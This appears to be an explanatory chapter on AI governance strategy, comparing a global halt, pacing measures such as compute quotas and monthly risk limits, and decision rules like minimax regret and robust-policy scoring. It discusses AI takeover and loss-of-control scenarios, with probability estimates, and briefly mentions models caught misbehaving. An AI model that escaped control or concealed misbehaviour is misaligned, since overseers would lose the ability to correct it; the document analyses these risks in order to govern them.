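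They don't expect the light-touch scenario to last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. The path without a halt may therefore lead to a national project. The halt is still five levels better than that baseline. It no longer gains anything from reducing misuse, which is low in both scenarios, but it gains more from reducing the risks of war and lock-in.

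Policy has changed since 2025. California's SB 53 is in force, and the EU has required reports of serious incidents since August 2026. The US federal government has been slower. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the administration has opposed international AI governance because it would put the US at a disadvantage against China, though its position may be softening now that AI models can find and exploit real security holes.

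### What the best strategy depends on

Barnett and Scher assume that alignment, getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, is very hard. If alignment were easy and the risk of loss of control were low in every scenario, the halt's lead over light-touch would shrink from five levels to three.

The time left before transformative AI also matters. Most proposals for governing it follow one of three strategies. Cooperative development lets several developers continue while relying on regulation, international agreements and defensive technologies, such as better cybersecurity. Under strategic advantage, the US and its allies race to build aligned AI first and use it to keep others in check. A global moratorium stops development beyond some level of capability. The table shows which strategy the arguments support if all three are achievable.

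| Time until transformative AI | Alignment is easy | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperation | Cooperation with strong government involvement, or strategic advantage | Moratorium, especially under 10 years |
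| Over 20 years | Cooperation | Cooperation | Cooperation |

If advanced AI is decades away, regulators and defenders can catch up, and an early race would provoke rivals without securing a lasting lead. If it is close and alignment is easy, the main dangers are misuse and hostile states, which a centralized project may be best placed to contain. If alignment is very hard, it hardly matters who wins the race, because nobody could control the result. A moratorium can make sense even when alignment is easy if AI would otherwise arrive before society had any time to prepare.

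These judgments are rough, and some would change without the assumption that every strategy is achievable. A moratorium needs the most international cooperation, so a low chance of success or patchy enforcement could outweigh its advantages.

Cooperation leaves other choices open. Governments that start with cooperation can tighten it into a moratorium if alignment proves hard, whereas a race destroys the trust they would need to stop. A decision-maker who doesn't know which cell of the table describes the world should give some weight to this flexibility, though it matters little if the evidence for changing course would arrive too late.

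### Pacing development

A government could also slow AI without choosing between a full halt and business as usual. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if it becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In response, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes four options for domestic rules:

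1. A temporary pause would stop companies from improving their frontier models. The government could enforce it by making them spend all their computing power on serving customers.
2. Computing quotas would reserve, for example, 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that it must publish, leaving 5% for improving its models.
3. A limit on automated research would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
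4. A risk limit would require each company to keep its existential risk below, for example, 1% a month, as estimated by independent assessors with access to its systems.

The measures are ordered from easiest to hardest to carry out. A pause needs almost no preparation, so it can be used while officials set up something better. AI Futures Project proposes then adopting either the quotas or the research limit. If companies have to publish their safety research, auditors don't have to decide what counts as safety, because a company that used the quota to improve its models would be sharing the results with its competitors.

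The risk limit comes last because it needs skilled assessors who can resist pressure from companies and governments, but it is the group's ideal because it targets danger directly. Fixed quotas gain most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak, but extra time is more useful later, when the risks are greater and AI can help with safety research. Unlike a quota, a risk limit also rewards a company for withdrawing a model that it catches misbehaving.

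For illustration, the group supposes that AI would take 1.5 years at full speed to get from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% on that path, and at about 40% with a risk limit that still keeps the US ahead of China. The limit would lower the risk by about 35 percentage points, but the remaining risk would be intolerable in any other industry.

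Under a monthly limit, however, the total risk still grows over time. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of a takeover would reach 40% after about 17 months. If pacing stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, the chance would reach 60%. Assessors would therefore have to lower the monthly limit as the slowdown got longer.

Competition from China limits how long the US could slow down alone. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. Raschka's later estimate of a lead of about three months may leave less time. An agreement with China could allow a slowdown of years or decades. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group presents as a recommendation and not a prediction, a US-China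 deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to TIMEWELL, the alternatives *AI 2040* sketches include sabotaging China, using some of the American lead to work on safety, racing at full speed and halting indefinitely.

Choosing which plan to work on depends on how likely each plan is, as well as how much it would reduce risk. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under the most ambitious of five plans and 75% where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. After considering how likely each plan is, Greenblatt recommends concentrating on two less ambitious ones, one of which relies on a small safety team with little support inside its company.

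### For and against a halt

Barnett and Scher favor a halt because researchers can't yet inspect the goals of an advanced AI system and may need decades to learn how. In their view, a misaligned superintelligence would be equally deadly whether the US or China built it, so winning a race would achieve nothing. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as signs that countries can give up a harmful technology together. They concede that AI is a harder case, because it is far more useful in the short term and the same computers can be used for both harmless and dangerous purposes.

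Opponents can accept that danger and still object to a halt because it postpones AI's benefits, inspections could expose commercial and military secrets, and a body able to shut down AI worldwide could abuse that power. Barnett and Scher think this risk of abuse is lower under a treaty with equal duties for all members than if one country controlled AI alone, but they still rate the risk of harmful lock-in as medium.

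A halt can also create a danger if it collapses. If countries agree not to train frontier models but keep building data centers, all that computing power would become available for training at once if the deal ended. AI Futures Project proposes, as a safeguard, an arrangement that would destroy the computing power if the deal broke down. This could deter a government from leaving, though each side would have to trust that the mechanism wouldn't go off by mistake.

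Because political support for a halt is lacking, Barnett and Scher mainly ask governments to build the off switch now and decide later whether to use it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is very hard, and that a timely halt would then cut the risk by 30 percentage points. If building the off switch early raises the chance of a timely halt from 10% to 40%, it lowers the overall risk by 0.2 × 0.3 × 30, or 1.8 points. These numbers are invented, but the benefit is proportional to the chance that alignment is very hard, so someone who puts that chance at 2% would value the off switch only a tenth as much. The cost of building it and the chance that a government would use it wrongly would also reduce its value.

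### Choosing by regret

An analyst can compare regrets without assigning probabilities. An option's regret in each future is the gap between its gain and the best gain available in that future. The two invented measures from the three-period example, the audit requirement (A) and the later emergency control (B), illustrate the method.

| Choice | Gain if risk rises | Gain if risk stays flat | Regret if risk rises | Regret if risk stays flat | Worst regret |
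|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

The minimax regret rule picks B, the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Choosing B when risk stays flat falls 0.3 points short of the best option, while choosing A when risk rises falls 0.8 points short.

Expected value favors the other option if the chance of rising risk is below the 27% threshold calculated earlier. A very cautious legislator might instead choose the option with the best worst-case result, which is again A, because A gains at least 0.3 points while B might gain nothing.

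This comparison assumes that the government can adopt only one measure. Adopting both would gain 3.6 points if risk rises and 0.2 if it stays flat. The worst regret would be 0.1, and the combination would have a higher expected value than A alone if the chance of rising risk were above 5%. Looking for a better option can be more useful than refining the rule for choosing among existing options.

Minimax regret works badly when AI causes extinction in one of the futures considered. The loss from not halting AI in that future is so large that the rule will favor a halt, however unlikely that future is. Adding a future in which a halt leads to a permanent world dictatorship could reverse the result, again regardless of how likely that future is.

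### Measures that help in most futures

A robust option performs acceptably in every future under study, even if it is best in none. *AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, looks for robust policies for Europe. Its five futures are a plateau in AI progress, domination by a few companies, a US-China arms race, international diplomacy after a serious incident or warning, and a takeoff in which AI improves itself. Evaluators rated more than forty policies on urgency, political prospects, difficulty and robustness. CFG kept twenty, giving extra weight to those that evaluators recommended with confidence or put in their top ten.

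The six most urgent are a unified capital market, better pay for AI experts in government, special zones for data centers, AI-powered cyber defense, research on protecting models from misuse, and basic safety science. Half of the twenty extend beyond AI, as expected, since strong institutions and cheap finance help in almost any future. But CFG deliberately favored robust and politically feasible options over ones that suit a single scenario, so a global halt was very unlikely to be chosen, even if it were essential in the takeoff future.

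Mengesha and colleagues apply a similar idea to governments' ability to handle an AI crisis. They list 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing the deployment of an AI system. They test these against nearly thirty scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They vary three yes-or-no features within each category, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to avoid picking only familiar scenarios.

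For each pair of capability and scenario, raters judge whether the capability is relevant, whether the response would fail without it, how effective it is and how much harm it does to others. Two simple counts follow from these ratings:

- The no-regret count is the number of scenarios in which the capability is relevant, at least partly effective and free of severe side effects.
- The insurance count is the number of globally catastrophic or existential scenarios in which the capability is at least partly effective and nothing else can replace it.

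Suppose one capability helps in 24 scenarios but is irreplaceable in only two catastrophic ones, while another helps in six catastrophic scenarios and is irreplaceable in all of them. The first ranks higher on the no-regret count, 24 to 6, and the second ranks higher on insurance, 6 to 2.

"No-regret" has a looser meaning here than in the calculation with A and B. Measure A is no-regret in the everyday sense because it beats doing nothing in both futures, but it has the larger worst regret. A capability with a high no-regret count can still be unsafe, because it could help in 24 scenarios and do severe harm in the others.

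In a pilot covering 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. If that held up in a full study, a government could start on both before agreeing how much risk to accept. The exception was a rule that counted only decisive actions. Under that rule, containing deployment ranked first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilizing institutions qualified in 4%.

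Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If that is right, any one of them would add almost nothing without the others, and the counts would overstate its value on its own. The method also estimates what governments need, not what they already have, so scoring improvement would require an audit of existing capabilities.

### Probabilities hidden in the scenarios

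Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but with two options and two futures, it always leads to the same choice as maximizing expected value with a 50% chance of each future. An analyst who uses it to choose between A and B is therefore acting as if rising risk were as likely as flat risk, whether or not anyone believes that.

Adding a scenario can change which measure the rule favors. Suppose there is a third future in which risk rises but comes from systems that B does not control. A still gains 1.7 points, while B has no benefit and loses 0.5 points, so B's worst regret becomes 2.2. The rule now favors A, even if the third future has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring.

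Counting scenarios implicitly gives each one equal weight. The US government once planned for emergencies with 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues note that this skewed the resulting list of capabilities. They acknowledge that their own collection of scenarios becomes "the implicit weighting". However, adding explicit weights would bring back the forecasts they distrust, and choosing scenarios by published rules at least lets critics see the bias. CFG chose its five futures through internal assessment and outside feedback, so its team's judgment of what is plausible also shaped the results.

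Convergence Analysis accepts that few strategies will work in every scenario, so planners must still judge which scenarios are more likely. This is often easier than forecasting the whole baseline. To choose between A and B, a committee only has to agree on whether the chance of rising risk is above or below 27%.
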